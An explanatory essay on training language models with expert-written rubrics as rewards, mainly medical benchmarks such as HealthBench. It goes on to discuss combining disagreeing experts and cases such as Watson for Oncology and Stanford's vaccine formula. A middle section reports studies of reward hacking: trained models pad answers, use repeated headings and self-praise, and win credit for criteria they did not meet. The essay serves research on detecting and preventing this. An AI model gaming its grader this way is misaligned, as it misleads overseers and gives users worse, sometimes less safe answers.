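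OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. That may not be a high standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a statistical model left 81.8% of the variation in physicians' yes-or-no judgements unexplained. The Decoder also reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without help.

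In 2026 OpenAI researchers released a harder test for clinicians' own use of chatbots, HealthBench Professional. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. For comparison, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected answers from specialists who had unlimited time and access to the web. The best system they tested, GPT-5.4 in a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored these specialists. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* listed these scores in May 2026:

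| System | Score |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

Scores on the original HealthBench now often include an adjustment for length, because long answers tend to satisfy more criteria. LLMReference's *HealthBench* listed three models with adjusted scores between 55.8 and 57.0 in June 2026.

Rubrics also need adapting to local practice. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of 80 HealthBench cases, a language model drafted criteria and a physician selected and edited them. Two other reviewers both approved 93.6% of the edited criteria, but they approved so many that they would have agreed about as often by chance. They also never saw the raw drafts, so their approval doesn't show how well the model writes criteria by itself.

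### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a training method. The researchers collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and had GPT-4o use each answer to write a rubric for its question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, which GPT-4o labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using a smaller version of GPT-4o to grade its answers.

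One rubric contains exactly the kind of limit that a formula misses. A patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives

40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents

but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula and 5 for the safe dose. An answer that recommended all 780 without a warning could still earn 8 of the 22 positive points for the formula and the patient's details, and would lose only 1 for the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection. In training, the researchers replaced these points with a fixed weight for each label.

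The study compared two ways of combining the criteria: a program added up the weights of those an answer met, or the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of ten. Training on the single mark worked best, with a HealthBench score up to 31% higher than training on marks given without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

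These gains may be partly misleading, because the same small model graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test. A model that had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes would have scored well on both.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested the results on 1,000 others, to compare physicians' criteria with a model's:

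| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's criteria were about as useful as the physicians', but only when the model had a good answer to work from. An expert can therefore write a good answer and let the model turn it into criteria. These criteria would miss limits that the expert followed but didn't state. For example, a doctor's reply about the feverish child would not recommend a cold bath, but it probably wouldn't warn against one either.

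The model's rubrics were weakest in their negative criteria, or "pitfalls". In a separate test, removing all the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating how a model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) found in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that models trained on human-written rubrics outperformed models trained on synthetic ones on seven of nine measures. One of their two training sets contained 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with 18 expert-written criteria per problem.

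Experts can also explain their judgements and leave someone else to write the rubric. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and say why some found better documents. These reasons became four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. Before training, the researchers checked that the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had. Combined with an automatic measure of search results, the rubric improved retrieval by up to 6% over a pass-or-fail reward. But the training questions came from Natural Questions, a general set, so the result does not show how well the rubric captures financial expertise.

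### Adding criteria during training

Some mistakes appear only once training has begun. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores the same as one that doesn't. Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences during training. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version, and turns meaningful differences into new criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written rubric.

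On the expert problems, measured only against human-written criteria, the scores were:

| Training | Score | Preferred by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 31.9% |
| Model-written rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4% |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria | 41.5 | 56.5% |

The judge preferred the answers even more often, in 61.0% of cases, when the original, untrained model was the comparison, and the rubric score was almost the same. Typical additions rewarded answers for being practical or for avoiding long lists.

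Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding those criteria therefore lowers the limit on the error, but the proof does not provide a way to find them. Comparing the answers might expose the cold bath, since answer B recommends it and A does not, but would reveal no difference if every answer recommended it. Even when the answers differ, the model still has to identify the bath as a fault, and no physician checks the new criterion.

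### What models learn to exploit

In 2026 several groups studied what happens when a model trains against a fixed rubric for a long time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models from different companies check the results.

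With the weak grader, the model increasingly received credit for criteria its answers did not meet. Early in the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

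A better grader did not make the rubric complete, though. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the strongly graded medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings out of seven were:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
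| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. They also included 60% of the safety disclaimers the rubrics required, up from 26%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. They could not show that this imbalance caused the decline, but it would reward a model for adding material.

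Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked when the decline began by grading a medical model on HealthBench's Hard subset every 20 training steps. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. Rezaei and colleagues mention a simpler trick from earlier research, in which answers include self-praise such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader often accepts it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for studying such tricks, in which known biases are planted in the grader.

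*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two kinds of HealthBench criteria. After training, a small model's score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' shared criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' shared criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

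The researchers attribute this to how points add up. A correct decision about urgent care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, though it is much harder to get right. They tested the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

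No clinician graded the trained answers in these three studies. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against experts' pass-or-fail labels on 200 other questions, and the judges did about as well as human graders. In the two studies that used HealthBench as the main test, physicians wrote the criteria but models applied them. All three studies also trained on rubrics written largely by models, and experts' own rubrics might be harder to exploit. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on things to avoid. Yet when Mahmoud and colleagues tested their model on HealthBench, its score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly worse overall.

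### Making rubrics harder to exploit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria, such as those for deciding how urgently a patient needs care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, so meeting the easy ones can't make up for a missed decision. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. These rules resemble the constraints used for fertilizer and drug doses, although points from one group can still offset points lost in another.

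Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' shared criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone was not the problem. The full method scored 36.8 on the shared criteria, above the 26.0 for ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. It also scored higher than ordinary rubric training on the specific criteria.

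Yang and colleagues instead removed a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on a trick that satisfied one criterion. With about half the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply. Removing 60% made the medical results slightly worse than removing none.

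Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, also count how much of an answer is worth including. Their method splits an answer into sentences and calculates its *precision*, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the criteria. It combines this with *coverage*, the share of positive points earned:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

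This version gives the two parts equal weight. If the answers about the child's fever use one sentence per item, the results are:

| Answer | Coverage | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 0.89 |
| B | 1.0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |

Answer A now wins, even though no rule mentions cold baths. In the medical experiment, the method produced answers 2.6 times shorter than those from ordinary rubric training, with similar coverage. A model judge chose them over the untrained model's answers in 68.0% of comparisons, compared with 10.6% for answers from ordinary rubric training.

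But the necessity test penalizes good advice outside the rubric just as it penalizes the cold bath. If answer A also suggested checking whether the child had recently been vaccinated, that sentence would lower the answer's precision. The method therefore makes unlisted dangers less likely, but it also discourages useful advice that the expert forgot to list.

Better rubrics may help too. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to improve model-written criteria and reports gains that did not come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

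### Explicit criteria and unwritten knowledge

Rubrics are useful because people can read and correct them. If a model receives a low reward for its answer about the bicarbonate dose, a doctor can see which criterion it failed and dispute the criterion or its weight. She could not do this if the criteria were implicit in a neural network. Rubrics can also help a weak grader, because checking one specific statement is easier than judging a whole answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, graders of every size matched human preferences better with a rubric than without one, and the smallest graders improved most.

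How much a rubric reveals depends on how people wrote it. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set the weights by hand, without clearly explaining why some items matter more than others or linking each item to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead takes its criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes their origin easier to check but leaves out whatever the guidelines omit. Gunjal and colleagues found that asking the grader for one overall mark can also improve results, but then nobody can see exactly how it weighed the criteria.

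The opposing view is that a checklist contains only what someone could already put into words. Experts leave out many of their own decision steps when they teach, and there is little reason to expect their rubrics to be more complete. Mahmoud and colleagues add that a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but hardly every way an answer could be misleading or subtly false. Their judges noticed the decline in quality only when comparing whole answers without the rubric.

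A critique loop can reconcile the two views, because a doctor who read answer B could add the cold bath to the rubric as a fifth criterion. She would need to see answers from late in training as well as early ones, since Yang and colleagues' model improved for the first 240 steps.

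## What if the experts disagree?

Physicians often disagree about what a good answer needs, so a second doctor might take the cold bath back out of the rubric. The optimizer still needs an objective, so someone has to combine the experts' views or choose between them. Which method makes sense depends on why they disagree.

### Noise, circumstances and values

Some disagreement is *noise*, where the same expert answers the same question differently on different days. Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, measured it in an Italian radiotherapy department. Five oncologists and four physicists scored 65 treatment plans from 1 to 7. A typical pair of colleagues gave the same score to 28% of the plans, compared with 14% for random scoring. One oncologist and one physicist scored all the plans again at least a month later, and they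 matched their earlier scores on only 40% and 52% of them. Much of the disagreement between colleagues may therefore have been noise, though only two people took the repeat test.

The specialists agreed more on the simpler question of whether a plan was acceptable at all. Pairs gave the same answer in 79% of cases, and the two specialists who repeated the exercise matched their own earlier answers in 86% and 97%. Still, for 15 of the 65 plans, one specialist would have used the plan unchanged while another judged it unacceptable.

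Researchers can measure the noise in people's answers only if they repeat their questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which patient should receive a kidney, and faced the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks.

Experts may also disagree because they work in different circumstances. If one agronomist allows four passes on clay and another allows six on sand, each might choose the other's limit on the other's soil. A compromise of five would suit neither field, so the objective needs a feature for soil type. Hospitals also vary in their use of vasopressin, a vasopressor, and some of that variation could have local causes.

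Records of decisions can leave out the reasons for them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of two clinicians who override a computer's suggestion of the same diabetes drug. One is an experienced doctor who has seen that the patient's potassium is high, and the other is a novice nurse practitioner who doesn't know the drug. The paper's method therefore estimates each clinician's competence separately from the preferences behind the override.

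Finally, experts who agree on all the facts may still disagree about *values*, such as how much grain to give up for cleaner water. To isolate this kind of disagreement, an engineer can repeat some questions, ask everyone about the same field, and show outcomes instead of plans, so that different yield forecasts don't affect the answers.

Even close colleagues can differ consistently in their judgments. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow grade the severity of the same 60 cases. They trained a model on each consultant's grades and ran the models on 2,600 other records. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the models reproduced their own consultants' grades well but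 agreed with each other at only 0.27, which suggests that those consultants applied consistent but different standards.

A method that assumes one right answer can mistake such differences for errors. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a program that learns one shared reward and how far to trust each expert. The program gives noisy experts little influence and reverses the answers of anyone who consistently contradicts the shared reward. This protects against sabotage, but it might also reverse the answers of a water specialist who always puts the stream before the harvest. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines them case by case. In simulated robot tasks, this predicted preferences more reliably than a single model, which has to average incompatible answers.

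### Three specialists and one field

Suppose three specialists advise on the wheat field. Each has one limit that she would not break for any gain, and no opinion on the other two, which lie outside her subject. Breaking any of the limits would add 150 kg to the reward. The engineer writes each limit as a penalty of 300 kg, which is enough to enforce it in that specialist's own objective, and then averages the three objectives:

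| Penalty (kg) | Agronomist | Soil specialist | Water specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen after flowering | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Driving on wet soil | 0 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
| Spreading beside the stream | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

Each average penalty is below the gain of 150 kg, so the optimizer breaks all three limits, and every specialist rejects the plan. Averaging treats each zero as a preference for a lower penalty, although the specialist who gave it simply had no opinion.

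A majority vote can lead to the same plan. Suppose the specialists compare four plans:

| Plan | Limits broken | Gain (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| C | None | 0 |
| D | Flowering | 150 |
| E | Flowering, wet soil | 300 |
| F | Flowering, wet soil, stream | 450 |

Each specialist prefers any plan that stays within her limit to any that breaks it, and otherwise wants more grain. The soil and water specialists prefer D to C. The agronomist and the water specialist prefer E to D, since both plans break the agronomist's limit. The agronomist and the soil specialist prefer F to E for a similar reason. Each change wins two votes to one, yet all three prefer C to F.

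This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which majority preferences run in a circle although each person's preferences are consistent. No reward function can reproduce a cycle, because it gives every plan a single number. If the engineer asks only about neighbouring plans, she will not notice the cycle. From the answers, the Bradley–Terry model would fit odds of 2 to 1 for each step, and so 8 to 1, or 89%, for F over C, although none of the specialists would choose F over C. Questions that change only one or two features, like those in EARS, carry this risk.

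Asking about all six pairs gives a better result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every pair comes up equally often and each plan can have any score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks plans by how many votes they win. This is the *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule. C wins six of its nine votes, D five, E four and F three, so C, the safe plan, ranks first. The Borda count favours plans that most people find acceptable over plans that divide them, but adding near-copies of one plan to the list can change the result.

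Most objectives in this field are weighted sums, so one plan's score cannot be set independently of the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under this constraint, a weighted sum fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can contradict a preference that everyone shares. The same weights have to fit every comparison at once, so many comparisons about other matters can outweigh a unanimous one.

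*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of preferences that a weighted sum cannot represent. If three options have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, one weight can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so the middle one never comes first. A formula with only a weight on passes could not rank four passes above both three and five, even if every expert preferred four. The paper's remedy is to add the smallest possible corrections to the scores of individual options. New plans have no such corrections, so a second version also reduces the errors of the weighted sum itself. On one set of real preferences, the weighted sum from this version violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley–Terry fit.

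### What each way of combining experts assumes

In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. The method assumes that they disagree mainly because of noise or missing information. It would probably work for the three specialists, who could adopt each other's limits once they had heard the reasons. If they disagreed about values, further rounds might only produce wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

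The Italian specialists had all contributed to a shared list of planning priorities, though not by the Delphi method. When software generated plans from that list, pairs of colleagues agreed on whether a plan was acceptable in 93% of cases, compared with 80% for the plans the hospital had used. But the specialists also gave the software's plans higher scores, and colleagues may agree more readily about good plans.

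Averages and majority votes work well when experts disagree because of noise, since independent errors tend to cancel out. Even then, the result depends on which experts are included. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and tested how well it identified patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there. It scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose grades a program could reproduce well scored 0.44. However, a program may also fail to reproduce a consultant's grades because the consultant follows subtle rules that it can't learn from only 60 cases.

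Averages also don't show who loses. Halpern and colleagues compare an outcome worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, so someone who prefers the first outcome needs a different rule, such as multiplying the values.

Keeping the strictest limit means assuming that every limit is well founded and that caution sacrifices little. For the three specialists, this rule selects plan C and gives up 450 kg of reward. It also magnifies noise. If five agronomists all mean "about five passes" but answer 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5, the cap becomes four, and asking more experts can lower it further but never raise it. Strict limits can also conflict, as in the earlier example of fluids for sepsis patients with heart failure.

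Separate objectives for each user suit differences in circumstances and personal values, provided that each user answers enough questions and bears the consequences of their own choices. The second condition fails when a farmer drops the water specialist's limit, because the farmer gains the grain but the fertilizer pollutes the stream for people who live below the farm.

The last option is to leave the weights open and show the expert a *trade-off curve*, or Pareto surface, of plans in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) tests programs that learn a set of such plans for intensive care, where survival can conflict with a short stay. The comparison programs add the goals together with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

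This assumes that the person choosing can judge the trade-offs, and experts sometimes change their minds. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, had physicians use sliders to choose radiotherapy plans for 22 former patients. Two weeks later, the physicians compared their choices with the plans that planning staff had made for the actual treatment, without knowing which was which. They preferred the staff's plan in 12 cases and their own in 5, with no preference in the other 5. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results give no sign that physicians choose better plans when they control the trade-offs. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* notes that physicians' choices among such trade-offs vary appreciably with their experience.

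### Sliders for choosing antidepressants

Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, compared weights from a panel with each clinician's own weights. They recruited 28 clinicians, and 22 completed the study (13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care doctors). The clinicians chose among five antidepressants for three invented patients. For each drug, the program showed the probability of remission and of three side effects (weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue). The researchers wrote these probabilities themselves, drawing on the literature and expert opinion.

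The weights can easily change the choice. For one patient, sertraline offered a 46% chance of remission and a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, compared with 39% and 5% for bupropion. Bupropion's risk of sexual dysfunction was 20 percentage points lower, but its chance of remission was 7 points lower. On these two outcomes alone, bupropion is the better choice if a point of sexual dysfunction matters more than 0.35 points of remission (7/20).

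Each clinician saw one patient under each of three conditions, in random order. In the first, the program showed only the probabilities. In the second, it ranked the drugs by a weighted sum, using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient. In the third, clinicians set the weights with sliders and saw the ranking change immediately. They were meant to choose a drug before using the program and again afterwards.

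| | Probabilities only | Panel's weights | Clinician's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.41 | 4.18 |
| Said they had changed their choice | 54.5% | 36.4% | 59.1% |
| Actually changed their choice | 26.3% | 15.8% | 33.3% |
| Average time (seconds) | 405 | 321 | 356 |

The clinicians rated the sliders significantly more useful than either alternative, and the differences in time were not significant. One psychiatrist objected to the panel's weights because weighting outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". A primary care doctor preferred the panel's weights and asked what the point of AI was if physicians had to set them.

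The changes of choice are weaker evidence. The program had recorded a first choice in only 56 of the 66 cases, and the percentages correspond to 5 of 19, 3 of 19 and 6 of 18 choices. One clinician deciding differently would have almost erased the difference between the sliders and the bare probabilities. The patients were also invented, so there is no way to tell whether the changed choices were better. A study of this size can show that clinicians can use the sliders in about six minutes and that some resent a panel's weights. Researchers would need a much larger trial with real patients to find out whether patients recover more often.

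### A simulated compromise between patients and physicians

The antidepressant study left patients out, although some of its clinicians thought the sliders would help them talk to patients. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) had a program learn how much influence patients and providers should each have. They cite a survey about cholesterol drugs in which patients ranked the method and frequency of taking the drug second and third among six attributes, while providers ranked those two last.

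No patients or physicians took part in PiPrO itself. A language model, Llama 3.1, supplied 10,000 scenarios, each with a community version and a physician version. A small neural network scored both versions, and the program combined the scores:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The program used the result to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient would take a medicine as prescribed. The simulated community gave feedback on every case, but the program flipped a set share of the community's answers at random. The simulated physicians gave feedback on only some cases and were biased towards predicting that patients would take the medicine. For the first 100 rounds, the program learned only to predict outcomes. It then tried different values of α and moved towards those that led to more agreement from the two groups.

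The feedback therefore changed the policy mainly through one number, α. When the researchers made the community's answers noisier, α shifted towards the physicians, and when they made the physicians more biased, it shifted towards the community. With both problems, it stayed near 0.5. With neither, it rose almost to 1, so the physicians' score hardly counted. Yet in all four conditions the researchers checked, predictions were most accurate with α at about 0.4 to 0.6. Templin and colleagues acknowledge that seeking agreement can conflict with predicting outcomes correctly.

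The simulation also left out differences in values between patients and physicians, the kind of disagreement that had motivated it. Every scenario had one true outcome, and each group's feedback was a copy of that outcome distorted by its own noise and bias. If the groups had wanted different things, the program would have had no true outcome to show which α was right.

### Who counts as an expert?

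All these methods combine only the views that were collected. If the engineer had not invited the water specialist, even the strictest-limit rule would have allowed spreading beside the stream. The concerns of people left off a panel get zero weight unless a panel member shares them.

Doctors may not weigh costs the same way as the patients who bear them. In *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,784 people with type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians in China to choose between hypothetical drugs. Patients cared most about what they would pay each month, while physicians cared most about the risk of low blood sugar. Patients would pay 277 yuan (about $39) a month for protection against heart disease, but physicians thought 864 yuan ($121) was reasonable. An optimizer built on the physicians' answers could therefore recommend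 drugs that many patients would not think worth the price.

Patients have little chance to mention cost in some studies of treatment preferences. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies that compared the two groups. In the 24 that asked people to choose between treatments with listed attributes, only 5 of the 142 attributes concerned cost, while 63 concerned side effects. In those studies, patients tended to rank the benefits and process of treatment higher than physicians did, and physicians ranked side effects higher.

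On a farm, the tractor driver works the extra shifts, and the neighbours live with the smell and drink the water. Even if they know nothing about wheat, they know these burdens better than an agronomist does. Templin and colleagues describe projects in which residents reported pollution odours or marked industrial smoke in images, and researchers trained prediction and detection systems on this data.

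An engineer can ask agronomists to predict how much nitrogen will reach the stream, and ask the people who use the stream how much that matters to them. Someone still has to decide how much the neighbours' objections count against the farmer's income, and whether to encode those objections as a penalty or a constraint. That decision can't be calculated from the answers, because every way of combining them favours some people over others.

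One representative does not speak for a whole group either. Xiang and colleagues found six types of preference among the patients. The most common, shared by 31% of patients, was to choose mainly on cost, while patients of another type cared mostly about how well the drug worked. A panel with only one patient could easily miss either preference.

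## Where have medical systems built with experts failed?

People left off a panel may not learn what its objective omitted until a system built on that objective makes decisions about them. The AI Clinician remained a research system, but hospitals have used other systems that specialists helped specify. Three of these drew public criticism: IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, the formula used to rank Stanford's hospital staff for Covid vaccines, and the score used to allocate donated livers in the UK.

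### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology advised doctors on treating individual cancer patients by sorting possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, its knowledge came mainly from American treatment guidelines and from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The specialists recommended treatments for example cases, and IBM trained the program on their answers, so they did not have to write a formula or a list of limits.

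In July 2018, the medical news site STAT described internal slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in June and July 2017, as Healthcare Dive reports. The slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's own medical specialists and customers had identified, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says the slides attributed the problem to Watson's training, in which IBM's engineers and Sloan Kettering had used just a few invented cases instead of real patients' data and had relied on a few specialists more than on guidelines.

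In one example that Gizmodo retells, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warns of severe or fatal bleeding. Oncologists know about this danger, but their treatment choices for invented lung cancer patients would reveal it only if one of those patients was bleeding, so a small set of cases could easily miss it. Engineers could have taken this limit from the label and blocked the drug for such patients without interviewing anyone.

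Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from a test of the system and that no real patient had received it. It added that treatment decisions still need the judgement of the patient's own doctor. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to Fortune (2018), and said that it had trained Watson on 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products. The slides contradict IBM's further claim, reported in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), that Watson's advice rested on data from real patients. STAT found no reports of harm to patients, but a doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the hospital couldn't use the product for most cases.

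Hospitals outside the United States compared Watson's advice with the decisions of their own cancer teams. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several of the results:

| Country | Lung | Breast | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 96.4% | 93% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| Thailand (past cases) | 93% | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| China | 96.9% | 79.0% | not given | not given |

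A systematic review of 26 studies of IBM's Watson found that its agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. In the Thai cases, agreement was only 56% for cervical cancer. In Shanghai, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement across 250 patients, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

Many of these figures make the program look better than it was, because researchers typically counted a case as agreement if the team's choice appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients on this basis and found 82% agreement. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer and found 88% agreement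 when they counted both categories, but 42% when they counted only "recommended". Agreement also doesn't show that the program or the team chose the right treatment.

In the Chinese study, doctors disagreed with Watson mainly because of cost. In Thailand, they often disagreed because regional guidelines differed from American ones. The systematic review found lower agreement for older patients, for advanced disease and in places with limited access to the recommended treatments. A specialist in New York chooses among drugs that his hospital stocks and his patients' insurers usually cover, and he has no reason to mention either condition when he names a treatment. Watson's training therefore left out limits that doctors elsewhere faced every day. This narrow specification led to the disagreements over cost and access. The bleeding case looks more like a result of poor training and checking,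 since no hospital would have wanted that advice.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital organization, received its first Covid vaccines in December 2020 and used a formula to decide which staff should get them first. Specialists in ethics and infectious disease had worked on the formula for weeks. Michigan Public (2020) reports that the formula selected seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. Many of Stanford's residents regularly treated Covid patients, yet the formula also selected senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

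The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on a Thursday night, and about 100 residents and fellows protested the next morning. Tim Morrison, director of the hospital's ambulatory care team, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire (2020).

MIT Technology Review obtained a slide that outlined the formula. Each employee's "Vaccination Sequence Score" was the sum of points for age, job, and state guidance on who should come first. Age points rose steadily, with extra points for anyone over 65 or under 25. Job points depended partly on how common Covid was among staff in the same role and department. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents, who rotate between departments, were told they scored low because they were young and had no assigned location to enter into the calculation.

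A critic quoted by Government Technology compared a 68-year-old radiologist working from home with a 29-year-old resident who works in the emergency department every day. With invented weights, a formula of this kind could score them as follows:

| | Radiologist, 68 | Resident, 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Age (0.01 per year) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Over 65 or under 25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Covid among staff in the same role | 0.20 | 0.40 |
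| Covid among staff in the same department | 0.30 | 0 (none recorded) |
| State guidance | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.98 | 1.19 |

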